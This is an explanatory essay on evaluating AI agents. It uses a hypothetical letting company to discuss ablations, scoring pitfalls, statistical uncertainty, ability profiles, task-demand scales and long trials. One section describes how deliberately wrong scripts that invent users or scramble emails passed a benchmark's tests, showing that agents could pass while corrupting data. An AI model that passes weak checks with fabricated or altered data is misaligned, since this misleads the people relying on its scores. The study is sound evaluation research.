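The first four changes may have made no real difference, because a rise from 2 to 5 could easily be luck. The jump to 16 suggests that the photographs were the problem. But whoever wrote the descriptions may have helped the AI by mentioning the damage that mattered, so the company should have them written by someone who hasn't read about the dispute.

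This method can miss causes when there is more than one. Suppose the agent couldn't read the photographs and also couldn't find the lease. Fixing either problem alone would leave it failing, so neither would look like a cause. The company should also start with the easiest version of the task and add the obstacles back one at a time.

Test designers need to take particular care with the length of each exercise. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. A model that gets each sum right 97% of the time would pass only about 74% of these exercises, because each has ten chances for a slip, even though the model is no worse at addition. They call this amalgamation and warn that it makes models look less able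 than they are.

### Try to fool the marking

A test maker can check a marking program by giving it deliberately wrong work. Hua and colleagues did this with a task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark. The task requires an agent to write a script that uploads a list of users. They wrote three bad scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, because the tests checked that a correctly formatted file had arrived but not that its data was correct. One extra check caught all three and still passed the correct solution.

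They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this kind. On 13 of the tasks, an agent could change data it was supposed to preserve and still pass. That doesn't show that any model did so, and an agent trying to do the job honestly might rarely make such a mistake. But a passing score doesn't rule it out, and an employer would care a great deal about made-up customer records.

The company should also give its marking program correct work in an unusual form, such as a lease with the clauses in a different order, to check that the program accepts it. If the program wrongly rejects 5% of good work, an agent that is perfect at the first nine types will score 95% on them. Hua and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that flawed tasks or scoring can make agent benchmarks misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that deserves 20% could score anywhere from 0% to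 40%.

### Report each type, each harness and the uncertainty

Reporting only the average can lead developers to work on the wrong weakness:

| Improvement to the agent | Average | All ten tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 6% |
| Perfect on the first nine types | 91.0% | 10% |
| Disputes rise from 10% to 40% | 89.5% | 25% |

Perfecting the nine types that already work well is the better way to raise the agent's average, but a developer who wants the agent to handle whole tenancies should work on the disputes.

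The company should also say which harness it used. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that this makes the same model seem more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. The company could report results from both a common, simple harness, which is better for comparing models, and the best one customers can buy, which is better for deciding whether to use the agent. If the second harness includes a good image reader that raises the dispute score to 70%, the agent's chance of getting all ten tasks right rises to 44% without any change to the model.

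Small samples add another problem. If the agent passed all 30 tasks of some type, it might seem safe to call it reliable. But an agent that fails 9.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 30. The limit comes from solving (1 − failure rate)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of tasks, and dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer:

| Tasks passed without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
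|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |

The company has only 20 disputes, and the agent settled two of them, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Twenty disputes are enough to show a serious weakness, but not to tell whether next month's version, which settles four, is better.

Roig ran most models eight times on the whole test to measure how much their scores varied between runs. Repeated runs can distinguish an agent that always settles the same two of 20 disputes from one that has a 10% chance of settling each. The first might be useful if someone could recognise the disputes it handles well. But eight runs of 20 disputes still cover only 20 situations, so the company can't treat them as 160 separate tests.

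### Profiles based on human abilities

The company can't tell from these results whether the agent would be any good at a different job, such as assessing insurance claims. Some researchers try to answer such questions by building an ability profile, which scores a system separately on broad abilities that many kinds of work require.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people perform on mental tests. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and level of abilities of a well-educated adult. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

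| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The largest gap is in storing new memories. A person who reads a story today can usually retell it next week, but neither model could keep what it had learned after a conversation ended. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, and from that result the letting company might have anticipated the problem with the photographs.

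Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often hide such gaps with workarounds. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text each time, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. They expected rereading to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. It may work better than they expected, since GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take people about a working week, but those tasks don't require it to remember, for example, what a customer said last month.

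They recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store any memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) goes further and changes how the scores are combined. It calculates a range of averages that give increasing weight to the weakest abilities, then averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (Fourati's figure is a point higher than the one in the table) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

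Three members of this family give very different results for the letting agent. The ordinary average is 86.5%, the geometric mean is 76% and the harmonic mean is 51%. All three are far above 6%, the chance of getting all ten tasks right. How to combine the scores should depend on whether the job needs every ability, and no general formula can determine that.

Fourati's method is also unstable when a score is zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing its zero with 0.1% instead would raise the mean to about 31%. He notes that his 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but they measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

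Burnell and colleagues made their own list of ten abilities, including attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking). For each ability, they would place a system within the distribution of human scores instead of awarding points. A system at the 70th percentile for learning would do better than 70% of the people in the sample.

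This design takes more account of how much people differ, but its results need careful interpretation. If nearly everyone scores between 96% and 100% on an easy task, an AI system that scores 95% would rank near the bottom, even though it is only slightly worse than they are. A system that scores above the median on all ten abilities would be more of an all-rounder than most people. Only about 1 person in 1,000 would do so if the abilities were unrelated. Because they are related, the true share is higher, but still well under half.

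The profiles in the DeepMind paper are hypothetical, so its framework hasn't yet identified any gaps in real AI systems, but it has identified gaps in the available tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists learning, metacognition, attention, social understanding and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses) as the abilities with the weakest tests. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning a prize for a test of executive functions.

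Neither group has shown that its profile predicts how well a system will do on new tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues only hypothesise that a serious weakness in one of their ten abilities will make a system fail at some tasks that most people can do.

Critics doubt that human categories suit AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that a definition like Hendrycks and colleagues' requires competence in many fields but not the ability to cope with new conditions. It is also unclear whether a system qualifies if it can do these things only when prompted. Zhou and colleagues think that "working memory" and "processing speed" explain little about machines, yet the two make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

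A deeper problem is that psychologists based these categories on how abilities vary among people, and AI abilities may not follow the same pattern. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human categories may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. Still, human categories help show whether AI can take over work designed for people. If a job depends on remembering customers from month to month, a score of zero for storing memories matters whatever its cause.

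### Scales for what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues first wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more level-5 questions could lower its score to below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3 because it would still succeed at the same rate at each level.

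The journal version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), shows how this can resolve contradictory results. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, though all four supposedly tested mathematical reasoning. GSM8K requires little reasoning, and the hard part of OlymMATH requires a lot. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge. A reader who saw only one of these scores could have concluded that the model reasons very well or hardly at all, depending on the benchmark.

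The profiles of 15 models showed that size mattered most for knowledge, while training models to reason step by step made them better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, answering questions about people's minds. The last finding is tentative because it rests on only about 300 questions. That small number also shows a gap in the benchmarks, few of which test social understanding.

Unlike the other two groups, Zhou and colleagues tested whether their ratings predict success. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program on the question ratings and the model's past results. They checked how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The program did so 84% of the time on familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of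 the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, and training it took 300 hours of computing for each AI model, compared with four seconds for the statistical program.

This is the best evidence that any of the three designs can predict results on new tasks. But 75% accuracy still means many wrong predictions, and on new benchmarks the predictions lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, which are closest to today's systems. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. The scales also cover only text, so the letting company couldn't have used them to find out that its agent struggled with photographs.

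### Long trials with an open end

Burnell and colleagues say that tests of separate abilities can't replace trials of the whole job. The ability tests help explain failures, while the trials help people decide whether to use a system and predict its economic effects.

The letting company could have its agent manage a few flats for three months, with a member of staff ready to step in. The trial could reveal failures that none of the ten task types covers. The agent might promise a repair in one email and forget it by the next, or give two tenants the same parking space. When the staff find such a failure, they can turn it into a new task type and cheaply test the agent on it many times.

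Such trials are expensive, and their results are hard to repeat. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 of model use for each of their two research agents, not counting the time of the experts who rejected both papers. Two failures in two attempts are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Researchers would need 30 failures in a row to show that the rate is below about 10%, which would cost up to $90,000 in model use alone.

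A long trial is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds, but the record of what the agent did is much more informative. Both research agents gave up on promising ideas after small experiments, and researchers can test for that habit directly in shorter tasks.

Repeating a trial is difficult because an early choice can change what follows. If the agent offends a tenant in the first week, it will face different problems in the tenth. Real tenants also can't relive the same three months with a rival agent. A simulated office makes repetition easier, since the company can save the simulation's state at the start of the tenth week and run several agents from there. But simulated tenants may be more patient and predictable than real ones.

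### What a budget can buy

The company can't have a test that is broad, realistic, cheap and easy to compare with other tests. Suppose it has $60,000, and these invented prices include marking:

| Kind of test | Price each | Number it can afford | Failure rate still plausible if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | $20 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Realistic office tasks | $200 | 300 | 1% |
| Full tenancies | $20,000 | 3 | 63% |

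The short questions give the most precise result, but it applies only to short questions. An agent could pass all 3,000 and still mishandle most tenancies. Three full tenancies are much closer to the real work, but all three could go well by luck, and they might not include a dispute.

Realism also makes results harder to compare. A test that uses the company's own leases and software is ideal for choosing its agent, but a rival company would learn less from it, and a forecaster would learn even less. Fixed tasks let people compare models over several years, until the tasks leak or the best models pass them all. Replacing the tasks fixes both problems, but the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones. Researchers can link the two sets of results by keeping some old tasks for a while and testing several models on both old and new tasks.

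The right balance depends on who needs the answer. The company already knows that photographs are the likely problem, so it should spend most of its money on testing disputes with many kinds of photograph, and the rest on one supervised tenancy to look for problems it hasn't thought of. A forecaster should test many more jobs in less detail, including those that are hard to score, and repeat the same tests as new models come out.
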